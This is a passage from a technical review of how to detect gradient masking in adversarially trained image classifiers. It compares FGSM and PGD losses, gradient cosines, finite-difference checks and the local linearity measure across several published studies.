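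Masking can also vary from image to image within one network. For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues looked for up to 100 mutually perpendicular changes that each partly followed the gradient and fooled the network. At the two larger of their three budgets, they found no such changes to the single-step-trained Inception v3's inputs for about 80% of the images, but at least 90 for most of the others. The network may really be robust on some of the 80%. Still, a mean over such different cases describes few of them well, so it's worth plotting the per-image losses before averaging.

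These measurements all come from finished networks, but Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, followed the loss gap during training. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and plotted the mean loss under FGSM and PGD against the perturbation budget. At iteration 4,000, the two attacks produced similar losses at a budget of 8/255. By iteration 60,000, PGD produced a much higher loss than FGSM. When they trained the same architecture with PGD, the gap was small at both iterations.

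Vivek and Babu also tracked the distance between a network's logits for FGSM examples and for iterative ones. During FGSM training, this distance started small and began to grow after about 8,000 iterations. They then added it to the training loss as a penalty to discourage the two sets of logits from diverging. They report robustness on a par with multi-step training, but because their training minimizes this gap directly, the gap is no longer an independent check for gradient masking in the resulting networks.

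### Why one budget is not enough

The loss under FGSM can fall as the budget grows, even though the worst-case loss never does. Vivek and Babu found that the FGSM loss rose steadily with the budget for their PGD-trained network but not for their FGSM-trained one.

One test for masking is to measure the loss at several points on the straight line from the clean image to the FGSM example. Every point on this line lies within the perturbation budget, so if the loss peaks partway along and then falls, the size of the fall is a lower limit on how much loss FGSM missed. The test needs only one gradient per image and one forward pass per point. However, it can only find a peak on this line, so it misses any masking in which the gradient points the wrong way from the start.

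Teymourian and colleagues describe an extreme version of this pattern, which they call Epsilon Overfitting. After catastrophic overfitting, a network's accuracy under FGSM can be very low at one budget and very high at a slightly larger one. In one such network, accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. A step of 6/255 in the opposite direction, which should make an image easier to classify, also caused a sharp drop in accuracy.

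Their explanation is that FGSM training with a fixed step trains the network only on points at one distance from each clean image, so the network can lower its loss around those points without lowering it between them and the image. In line with this, a larger training budget moved the peak in FGSM accuracy to a larger test budget, and a smaller one made the peak sharper.

The table compares their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network with a PGD-trained network of the same architecture. The gaps are calculated from the accuracies they report.

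| Test budget | FGSM-trained: FGSM | FGSM-trained: PGD | Gap (points) | PGD-trained: FGSM | PGD-trained: PGD | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 37.98 | 70.87% | 70.50% | 0.37 |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 91.29 | 64.14% | 63.10% | 1.04 |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 58.03 | 50.86% | 45.94% | 4.92 |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 49.26 | 40.66% | 30.32% | 10.34 |
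| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 41.14 | 31.47% | 16.96% | 14.51 |

The FGSM-trained network has practically no robustness at any of these budgets, yet its accuracy gap ranges from 38 to 91 points. If an evaluator compared it with a second collapsed network whose gap peaked at a different budget, either network could have the larger gap, depending on which budget the evaluator chose.

The PGD-trained network's gap also depends on the budget, but it grows steadily, presumably because a linear approximation gets less accurate over a longer distance. A gap of 14.5 points would be alarming at 3/255 but is ordinary at 17/255. It therefore makes sense to measure the gap at several budgets, including some below the training budget, and to compare the resulting curve with that of a network known to be robust. Each added budget takes little extra computation for FGSM, which can reuse the same gradient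 with a different step size, but PGD has to run again.

### When PGD misses the worst case too

PGD's loss is a lower limit on the worst-case loss, so a weak PGD run makes all three measures too favourable. The loss gap and accuracy gap come out too small, and the gain ratio comes out too high (provided FGSM raises the loss at all). A third invented network, which masks its gradients against PGD as well as FGSM, shows how badly this can go wrong:

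| Network | Clean loss | FGSM loss | PGD loss | Loss gap | Gain ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robust | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Masked against FGSM | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.03 |
| Masked against FGSM and PGD | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Suppose an adaptive attack drives the third network's loss to 6.0. The network is then as vulnerable as the second one, but when measured with FGSM and PGD, its gain ratio is close to the robust network's and its loss gap is the smallest of the three. With the adaptive attack as the reference instead of PGD, its loss gap would be 5.7 and its gain ratio 0.03. The gap between FGSM and PGD can't reveal this vulnerability, because both attacks rely on misleading gradients. The raw losses do give grounds for suspicion, since the third network's loss under PGD is 0.35, far below the robust network's 1.8, but a report that gives only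 the gap or the ratio leaves them out.

PGD can fail in this way on real networks, and it fails partially on many more. Teymourian and colleagues tested a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with NuAT, a single-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. Averaged over training runs, its accuracy was 56.08% under FGSM, 29.37% under ten-step PGD and 7.13% under AutoAttack. The FGSM figure is 26.7 points above the PGD figure and 49.0 points above the AutoAttack figure. For the same architecture trained with PGD, these gaps are 5.2 and 9.9 points. In both cases PGD reveals only a little over half of FGSM's overestimate relative to AutoAttack, although it still ranks the two networks correctly.

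An iterative attack can still overestimate a network's robustness, and adding steps won't necessarily correct this. In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked two MNIST networks that kept about 92% accuracy under PGD with a limit on the overall (Euclidean) length of the change. An attack that averages the gradient over randomly shifted copies of the image reduced accuracy to between 0% and 3% at the same limit. The limit was large enough for the changes to be noticeable, and Li and colleagues didn't see a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

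## Measuring whether attack directions agree

An evaluator who has run FGSM and PGD on the same images can also compare the directions in which the two attacks changed them. The usual measure is the cosine between the two changes, which Gomes averages over a set of images:

$$C=\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\delta_F,\delta_P)\big]$$

Here $\delta_F$ is the change FGSM makes and $\delta_P$ is the total change PGD makes. Gomes runs PGD for ten steps, each a quarter of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues had used the same cosine as supporting evidence for masking. The cosine estimates $1-M_\epsilon$, where $M_\epsilon$ is the direction-based degree of masking defined earlier, using PGD's result in place of the unknown worst change.

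FGSM moves every pixel value up or down by the whole budget. If PGD also ends with every value at one of its two limits, the cosine equals $1-2q$, where $q$ is the share of values that the attacks moved in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.8 then means that they moved 10% of the values in opposite directions, and a cosine of 0 means that they did so for half, as expected if coin flips had chosen the directions.

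The calculation needs only the gradients for the two attacks. Like the accuracy gap, the cosine doesn't depend on the scale of the logits in a two-class network, unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Software often adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a zero gradient can produce a cosine of 0, which looks like complete disagreement.

### Following the attack's path

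On a linear loss, PGD keeps moving in the same direction, whereas on a curved one it has to change course. Gomes's PGD collinearity measures how much it does so by averaging the cosine between successive perturbations over $I$ iterations:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}\cos\big(p^{(i)},p^{(i+1)}\big)\right]$$

Gomes defines $p^{(i)}$ as the perturbation that PGD returns at iteration $i$. This could mean the total change so far or only the latest step, and the two can give very different results. Suppose PGD takes ten steps of equal length, each perpendicular to all the others. The cosine between successive steps is 0, which correctly reflects that the attack changes direction at every step. But each total includes the previous total, so the cosine between the totals after $i$ and $i+1$ steps is $\sqrt{i/(i+1)}$. This averages 0.88 over the nine pairs (ignoring clipping),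 which makes the attack look almost straight. Gomes reports a collinearity of about 0.04 for an undefended network, so he presumably compared individual steps.

"The latest step" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the step before or after clipping. If PGD starts at the clean image and the loss is perfectly linear, four steps of a quarter of the budget bring every pixel value to its limit. Clipping then cancels all the later steps, leaving zero vectors whose cosine is undefined, even though this network should score 1. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the steps before clipping, which means comparing the signs of successive gradients.

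Gomes's third directional measure uses DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the network. At each step, DeepFool treats the logits as linear, works out which class boundary would then be nearest and moves towards it, and it stops when the predicted class changes. Let $x'$ be the point where it stops, $k$ the original predicted class and $k'$ the new one. The measure is

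$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)\big],\qquad f(u)=\nabla_u\big(z_{k'}(u)-z_k(u)\big)$$

The two logits are equal on the boundary, so $f(x')$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the new class. If $x'$ is the nearest boundary point, this is also the direction of the shortest path from the image. A cosine near 1 therefore means that an attacker could have found the best direction from the gradient at the image. Gomes calls this measure "robustness information" in the text and "gradient information" in the results.

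It was the least successful of his measures, and he suggests two reasons. First, it relies completely on DeepFool, which may work better on some networks than on others. DeepFool also follows gradients, so masking can distort the result that the measure treats as correct. Second, the boundary lies farther from the image in a robust network, so the gradient has to stay accurate over a longer distance to get the same score. The measure has no fixed budget that would make the networks' scores comparable.

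### Comparing gradients at two points

GradAlign needs no attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced it in 2020 as a training penalty against catastrophic overfitting. It compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point within the budget:

$$\mathrm{GradAlign}=\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)$$

Each entry of $\eta$ is a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. If the loss is linear within the budget, the gradient is the same everywhere and GradAlign is 1. Computing GradAlign on a trained network takes two gradients per image. Using it as a training penalty takes more compute, because training must differentiate the gradients themselves.

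Teymourian and colleagues propose a close relative, PertAlign, which replaces the random displacement with the attack's own step. With $x'=x+\eta$ as a random starting point and $\delta$ as the step, it is

$$\mathrm{PertAlign}=\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x',y),\ \nabla_x L(x'+\delta,y)\big)$$

These are the gradients that PGD would use in its first two iterations if its first step were $\delta$. PertAlign is therefore similar to the first term of PGD collinearity, but it uses the raw gradients instead of their signs.

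Measuring PertAlign during single-step training adds little computation. Training already computes the first input gradient to build the attack. It then runs the network on the attacked image and works backwards through the layers to find the gradient for the weights. This backward pass normally stops at the first layer's weights, and continuing it to the pixels gives the second input gradient. The only other extra step is computing the cosine between the two input gradients. Both belong to the same network, because the weights don't change until afterwards.

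| Measure | What it compares | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM–PGD cosine | FGSM's change and the total change after ten PGD steps | 11 |
| PGD collinearity | successive steps of ten-step PGD | 10 |
| DeepFool-based cosine | gradients at the image and at the boundary | about 10 per DeepFool step with ten classes, plus 1 |
| GradAlign | gradients at the image and at a random nearby point | 2 |
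| PertAlign | gradients before and after the attack step | 2, but almost no extra work during single-step training |

Teymourian and colleagues prove a lemma that links PertAlign to the curvature of the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient at the starting point and let the step be $\alpha v$, with size $\alpha$ and direction $v$. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. For a small step, the new gradient is approximately

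$$g'\approx g+\alpha Hv$$

The added vector $\alpha Hv$ has one part parallel to $g$ and another perpendicular to it. The parallel part makes the gradient longer or shorter without turning it. The perpendicular part turns it by an angle of about $\alpha\|(Hv)_\perp\|/\|g\|$. For a small angle $\theta$, $1-\cos\theta\approx\theta^2/2$, so

$$1-\mathrm{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

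The misalignment grows with the square of the step size. If PertAlign is 0.98 for one step, doubling the step should reduce it to about 0.92 even if the network stays the same. Values for different budgets are therefore not comparable.

The lemma also applies to GradAlign, with the random displacement as the step. GradAlign therefore reflects the curvature in an average direction, while PertAlign reflects the curvature in the direction of the attack. Earlier work found that adversarial directions tend to be highly curved, and Teymourian and colleagues use this to explain why GradAlign is often higher than PertAlign in their runs. The difference disappears during catastrophic overfitting, which suggests that the loss has become strongly curved in almost every direction.

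But the lemma holds only for small steps. An FGSM step of 8/255 changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and its Euclidean length is about 1.7 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The loss may stop resembling a quadratic long before the step ends. The lemma explains why PertAlign falls as curvature grows, but an evaluator can't use it to convert a reading of 0.6 into an amount of curvature.

### When the attack lowers the loss

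The perpendicular part of $Hv$ leaves out curvature along the gradient, which also matters to an attacker. For example, a loss can rise along the gradient, level off and fall again without any sideways curvature. The gradient then shrinks as the attack approaches the peak but doesn't turn, so PertAlign stays at 1. Beyond the peak, the gradient reverses and PertAlign jumps to −1.

Teymourian and colleagues use a related quantity that changes gradually in this case. With $p=\mathrm{sign}(g)$, it is

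$$r=\frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

The ratio $r$ is the slope of the loss along the FGSM direction at the end of the step, divided by the slope at the start. It is 1 if the loss is linear and 0 if the step ends at the peak. The training method SORA uses a running average of $r$ to choose its step size. For a quadratic loss with $r<1$, a step of size $\alpha/(1-r)$ would have reached the peak. SORA uses this formula with a small constant in place of $\alpha$ and limits the result to twice the budget, so a low $r$ shortens the next step.

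An evaluator can also count abnormal adversarial examples, the attacked inputs whose loss has gone down. If the attack has a random start, the comparison is with the starting point:

$$L(x+\eta+\delta,\,y)<L(x+\eta,\,y)$$

The share of such examples in a batch is easy to interpret because it should be zero if the gradient is a good guide over the whole step. Single-step training already computes both losses, so counting these examples takes almost no extra computation.

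Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, closely links these examples to the onset of catastrophic overfitting and reports that suppressing them can prevent it. Lin explains this as a feedback loop. The decision boundary is slightly distorted at first, training on abnormal examples distorts it further, and it then produces more abnormal examples.

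The count is a delayed warning, though, because it includes only attacks that lower the loss. For a quadratic loss, the average slope over the step is halfway between the slopes at its two ends, so the loss changes by $\alpha\|g\|_1(1+r)/2$. This is negative only when $r$ is below −1, which means the attack has gone more than twice the distance to the peak. An attack that overshoots by less still raises the loss, so it isn't counted, even if PGD would have raised the loss far more.

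### What the cosines do during a collapse

Teymourian and colleagues tracked these quantities batch by batch while training a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM. PertAlign and GradAlign both began to fall at around batch 3775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated at around batch 3825. The lead was therefore about 50 batches, or roughly an eighth of an epoch if the batch size was the common 128. The share of abnormal examples rose only after the accuracies had separated, as expected from the quadratic calculation. In a SORA run that didn't collapse, all the measures changed smoothly.

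A lead of 50 batches is useful if the training procedure can react automatically, as SORA does. But the timing comes from the curves of a single run, and Teymourian and colleagues don't report how often PertAlign falls without a collapse. They show traces for other datasets and architectures, including one in which PertAlign fell both times the network collapsed and rose when it recovered in between. PertAlign's average is lower on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, than on CIFAR-10, so a warning threshold from one dataset may not suit another.

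Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked at the collapse more closely. Pan trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches, together with a running average of the weights. The cosine here is between the direction of the training attack and that of a ten-step PGD attack. Between the last healthy checkpoint and the next one, the network changed as follows:

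| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cosine with PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |

The rise in clean accuracy is consistent with masking. Once FGSM no longer finds harmful changes, the network is in effect training on clean images, so it gets better at classifying them.

The running average of the weights serves as a control. Over the same period, the network with averaged weights kept a cosine of 0.75 to 0.83 and an accuracy of 44% to 46% under PGD. The images and the attacks were the same, so the fall in the other network's cosine must have come from its weights. (Pan had to recalculate the averaged network's normalisation statistics first, because with outdated ones it performed no better than chance.)

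With measurements every 50 batches, the fall looks more gradual. The cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed only after that. This is the best evidence from a training run that masking has degrees. For a while, the gradient was a much worse guide than before, but accuracy under PGD stayed nearly normal. Comparing FGSM accuracy with PGD accuracy during that time would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

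But the two series don't fully agree. A decline that takes 200 to 300 batches should have shown up at one or two checkpoints of the coarser series, but the cosine in that series was still 0.82 just before the collapse. Pan smoothed the finer curves, which spreads a sudden fall over more batches, and some runs may collapse faster than others. It wouldn't be safe to rely on a warning of any particular length.

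Accuracy also fell in stages during the collapse. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and recorded when each one became persistently vulnerable to PGD. Of the images that were robust at first, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These images tended to have smaller margins when clean, with a median of 1.02 against 1.62 for the rest, and images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second training run. Pan tracked accuracy, not the cosine, but an average cosine could hide similar differences between images, so the per-image values are worth plotting too.

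Pan also mixed the averaged weights with the collapsed ones in varying proportions. As the share of collapsed weights grew, the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD, most steeply at a share of about 60% to 80%. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% throughout. Some mixtures therefore have intermediate robustness, and the networks are hard to tell apart by their training loss.

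A weak iterative attack can hide all this. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. Pan's three-step attack used steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel value at most 6/255 from its starting point, less than the budget of 8/255. An evaluator who used this attack as the reference would have concluded that the network had become far more robust.

### Where the cosines mislead

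A very small cosine may still be well above chance. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.003 for ImageNet. The cosine of 0.02 that Tramèr and colleagues measured on their masked ImageNet network is therefore several standard deviations from zero. The cosine doesn't show whether such weak agreement helps an attacker. As with the approximation ratio, undefended networks can also score very low, so a low cosine is evidence of masking only if the network also appears robust.

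Comparing only the signs of two gradients is a stricter test of agreement than comparing the gradients themselves. Every pixel value counts equally, including those whose gradient is so close to zero that a tiny disturbance can flip its sign. If the entries of two gradients follow a normal distribution and the gradients have a cosine of 0.9, their signs have a cosine of only about 0.71.

The effect is stronger when a few pixel values dominate the gradient. Suppose 100 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values determine almost the whole loss, and FGSM and PGD change those 100 in the same direction but the others in random directions. The two attacks reach nearly the same loss, so there is almost no masking, yet the cosine between their perturbations is only about 0.03.

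Mixing raw gradients with signs causes a further problem. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give the cosine between a gradient and its own sign vector:

$$\cos\big(g,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2}$$

This is 1 only if all the entries have the same size. If 100 of 3,072 entries are equally large and the rest are practically zero, it is 0.18. Comparing the raw gradient with PGD's change could then give no more than about 0.18, even on a perfectly linear loss. Comparing FGSM's change with PGD's, as Gomes's formula does, avoids this limit. Mehouachi and Jabari suspect that concentrated gradients help to cause catastrophic overfitting. If they are right, a cosine that depends on concentration could fall during a collapse partly because the gradients have become more concentrated.

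The attack's settings also affect both measures. One full-size PGD step from the clean image is identical to FGSM, so the FGSM–PGD cosine is 1 for every network. If PGD has a random start and its steps are too small or too few to cross the allowed range, some of the random noise remains in the final perturbation and lowers the cosine. Very small steps have the opposite effect on collinearity, because they make successive gradients similar on almost any network. According to the lemma, steps a quarter as long reduce the misalignment between successive raw gradients to about a sixteenth. A collinearity score from 40 short steps can therefore look much better than one from ten longer steps on the same network.

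Two attacks can also succeed by changing the input in different directions, as Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs did. A low cosine between the FGSM and PGD changes may therefore mean only that the attacks found different, equally harmful changes. Running PGD twice from different random starting points gives a useful comparison. If the cosine between the two PGD changes is 0.5, there is little reason to expect a much higher cosine between FGSM's change and either of them.

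When a defence randomizes the network, even two gradients at the same point differ, so the evaluator has to average over the noise before comparing directions. If a component returns a wrong gradient, GradAlign and PertAlign may compare two wrong gradients that happen to agree.

The FGSM–PGD cosine is only as reliable as PGD. Two collapsed networks from Pan's experiments, both trained with a modified single-step method, show how much this matters. The first had a seemingly healthy accuracy of 43.2% under ten-step PGD on validation images, but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Its cosine was 0.055, which was a sign of failure that could not be seen from PGD accuracy alone. However, its accuracy under FGSM was 74.0%, and the 31-point gap between its FGSM and PGD accuracies would also have been suspicious.

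The second network had 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images and a cosine of 0.854, slightly higher than the healthy network's before it collapsed. On test images, its accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan's explanation is that the network had memorized the validation distribution. But the validation and test figures come from attacks of different lengths, and AutoAttack found many adversarial examples that 50-step PGD missed. Masking against PGD, which would misdirect both attacks in the same way, is at least as plausible.

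## Measuring the size of the gradient and the accuracy of its linear prediction

A cosine compares directions and ignores how long the gradient is. The length is easier to measure, since it takes one gradient per image and no attack. Gomes proposes its average, the gradient norm, as a metric of masking:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_2\big]$$

Gomes expects masking to increase the gradient's norm, even though a longer gradient means a steeper loss, which should help an attacker. He has in mind masked networks on which FGSM fails. If the loss rises steeply at the image but a full FGSM step still doesn't fool the network, the loss has probably levelled off or fallen again before the step ends. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that single-step training lengthened the gradients of their Inception v3 network.

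The argument holds only for networks on which FGSM fails. An undefended network can also have long gradients, because small changes to the input raise its loss quickly. Short gradients are ambiguous too. A robust network has them because its loss rises slowly in every direction, but a masked network's gradients can also shrink almost to zero. The gradient norm alone is therefore not enough to rank networks by how much they mask their gradients.

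Gradient norms are comparable, even between similar networks, only if the evaluator computes them in the same way. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the norm by 255. Averaging the loss over a batch of 128 images before differentiating divides each image's gradient by 128. When an attack can change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, FGSM's predicted gain is $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, and two CIFAR-10 networks with the same Euclidean norm can differ in this prediction by a factor of up to 55. Some defences penalize the size of the network's derivatives during training, so their norms are low by design, whether or not the network has become more robust.

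### Gradients that round to zero

Defensive distillation is the classic defence that shrinks gradients. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the procedure. The designer trains a first network whose softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, divides every logit by a temperature $T$. The designer then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. For testing, the designer sets the temperature back to 1 without retraining, so the second network's logits, after division by the temperature, are about $T$ times as large as in training.

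Suppose $T$ is 30 and the correct class leads by 5 after division by $T$. At a temperature of 1 it leads by 150, and the other class gets a probability of about $e^{-150}$, or $7\times10^{-66}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. According to *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019), distillation shrinks the loss gradient by several orders of magnitude, in many cases making it too small for a 32-bit number to represent.

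The protection disappears when the attacker divides the logits by $T$ again. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that this restored the gradients and that the distilled network was no more secure than an ordinary one. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), an attempt to improve the defence, acknowledges that the original version destroys the gradients attacks need rather than reducing the network's error.

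Gradients can also be zero without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper, a task so easy that the networks become extremely confident. Mahmood and colleagues ran 20-step PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, and counted a gradient as zero when every entry was exactly 0. One ResNet-20 network had a zero gradient on the first step for all 1,000 images. A small convolutional network had one for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the empty ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

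Mahmood and colleagues traced the cause of zero gradients by recomputing the last layer by hand for two similar images. The first image, with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, had a zero gradient, while the second, with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, did not. The first image's smaller probability should be about $3.4\times10^{-43}$, which is below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision ($1.2\times10^{-38}$) but above the smallest it can represent. Whether the result is exactly zero may depend on how the hardware or software treats such small numbers. They add that graphics processors often use a less precise number format for convolutions, which can make zeros more common.

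To avoid the problem, they replaced the cross-entropy loss with the difference between the two logits. The table shows how much the cross-entropy attack overestimated the robustness of two ResNet-20 networks relative to the attack on the logit difference. One network was trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, and the other was also trained on borderline marks.

| Training images | Zero gradients on first step, of 1,000 | Overestimate at 8/255 (points) | At 16/255 | At 64/255 |
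|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear bubbles only | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Clear bubbles and borderline marks | 179 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 |

The network with more zero gradients has the smaller overestimate at every budget. At 8/255, neither attack fooled it on any image, so there is no evidence that its robustness at that budget was false. The other network had far fewer zeros, but its true accuracy was 0% at all of these budgets. Mahmood and colleagues point out that zeros can also appear later in an attack, so a count from the first step may be too low. A random start doesn't reliably prevent zeros. A zero gradient shows that the attack isn't working on that image, but not whether a better attack would succeed.

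But a very short gradient need not hinder FGSM or PGD, because both use only the sign of each entry. A gradient of length $10^{-16}$ gives the same step as one of length 1, provided its signs are right. Rounding can make the signs wrong before the gradient reaches zero. In the cross-entropy gradient, $p_y-1$ multiplies the gradient of the correct class's logit. When the other probabilities add up to less than about $3\times10^{-8}$, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p_y$ to 1. The term that would lower the correct class's logit then vanishes, while the terms that raise the other logits may remain.

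*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) identifies such rounding, together with numbers too small to represent, as a main reason cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. Yu proposes rescaling the logits by a factor chosen to minimize the error. In Yu's tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting attack was stronger than attacks with the ordinary cross-entropy loss or with two losses based on logit differences.

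### Checking a gradient against finite differences

A gradient of normal size can still be wrong, for example because a defence contains an operation that the software differentiates incorrectly. An evaluator can test for this by moving the image a short distance $\eta$ each way along some direction $v$ and comparing the measured slope with the one the gradient predicts:

$$\Delta_v=\left|\,v^\top\nabla_x L(x,y)-\frac{L(x+\eta v,y)-L(x-\eta v,y)}{2\eta}\,\right|$$

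The finite-difference check takes two forward passes per direction. Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used it to argue that their defence, DRIFT, does not mask gradients. DRIFT places a set of small filters in front of a classifier and picks one at random for each image. Training makes the filters' gradients point in different directions, so that an attack on one filter is unlikely to work on another.

Guesmi and Shafique tested an ImageNet classifier behind DRIFT with ten random directions per image and distances of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The median gradient norm was 1.67, and 90% of the norms lay between 0.44 and 5.72, so the gradients were neither vanishing nor exploding. The median mismatch $\Delta_v$ was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the distance. They concluded that the gradients were informative and not masked.

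At best, the check shows that the gradient is correct very close to the image. DRIFT's budget was 4/255 per pixel value. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for this classifier, a full-budget FGSM step has a Euclidean length of about 6.1. The longest distance in the check was 0.01, about 1/600 of that length. A network trained with FGSM until it collapses would probably pass the check, because its gradient is correct at the image and becomes misleading only farther along the step.

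DRIFT's figures may not establish that the gradient is correct at the image. A random direction in an image this large is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The gradient's norm is 1.67 and the image has 150,528 pixel values, so the typical slope along a random direction is only $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.004. The reported mismatches are at least that large, so a gradient of zero could have produced a similar median. Part of the mismatch may be rounding error, which the division by $2\eta$ magnifies when $\eta$ is small. It would be more informative to test along the gradient itself, where the predicted slope is 1.67 instead of 0.004, and to report the mismatch as a share of that slope.

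The distance between the two test points also matters when a defence rounds pixel values to a few levels. The loss then changes only in steps, and its gradient is zero within each step. If both points lie on the same step, the measured slope is also zero, so the check finds perfect agreement even though the gradient is useless to an attacker. To detect the problem, the points must be far enough apart to lie on different steps.

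Guesmi and Shafique's own attacks also cast doubt on their conclusion. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 57.62% when the attack averaged the gradient over five random draws per step, 44.39% with ten draws and 38.57% with twenty. The five-draw attack, which they also used for their main adaptive tests, therefore overestimated robustness by at least 19 points, even though the defence had passed the finite-difference check.

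### The local linearity measure

Testing the gradient's prediction over the whole budget requires much larger changes. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the local linearity measure as the largest error that the linear prediction makes anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

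If the loss is exactly linear within the budget, $\gamma$ is 0 and FGSM finds the worst change in one step. The further the loss is from linear, the larger $\gamma$ is.

Qin and colleagues use $\gamma$ to bound the loss that any attack can cause. The derivation starts by adding and subtracting the linear prediction:

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)=\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)+\big[L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big]$$

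The term in brackets can't exceed $\gamma$ in size, because $\gamma$ is its largest absolute value within the budget. Therefore

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)|\le|\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma(\epsilon,x)$$

The first term on the right is at most $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, the increase in loss that the linear approximation predicts for an FGSM step. The worst-case loss is therefore no higher than the clean loss plus this predicted increase plus $\gamma$. An attack can succeed because the loss is steep or because it curves above the linear prediction, and the gradient norm measures only the steepness.

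The bound would guarantee robustness if the evaluator knew $\gamma$ exactly, but $\gamma$ is a maximum, and finding it is as hard as finding the worst adversarial example. Qin and colleagues search for it with 50 steps of PGD, using the Adam optimizer to set the size of each step. This takes about 51 gradients per image, while comparing FGSM with ten-step PGD takes 11. The search follows the difference between the gradient at the current point and the gradient at the image, so it can fail for the same reasons as an attack. If both gradients have rounded to zero, the search never leaves its starting point, and the network may appear perfectly linear.

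#### What gamma shows in trained networks

Qin and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, generating each altered input with 1 to 16 PGD steps. They measured $\gamma$ during training at 8/255 and later attacked the networks with a logit-based attack that targets every class in turn.

| PGD steps in training | $\gamma$, order of magnitude | Accuracy under the strong attack |
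|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 46.14% |

The hundredfold difference clearly separates the collapsed networks from the robust ones. However, the experiment includes no partly masked networks, so it doesn't show that $\gamma$ rises with the extent of masking.

Qin and colleagues then used $\gamma$ as a training penalty, together with a penalty on the predicted gain $|\delta^\top\nabla_x L|$, in a method they call the local linearity regularizer (LLR). When they moved from a weaker attack to the strongest one, the LLR network's accuracy fell 2.18 points, from 53.32% to 51.14%. The accuracy of a network with ordinary adversarial training fell 5.64 points, from 54.43% to 48.79%, which put it below the LLR network. They suggest that even standard adversarial training may mask gradients to some extent.

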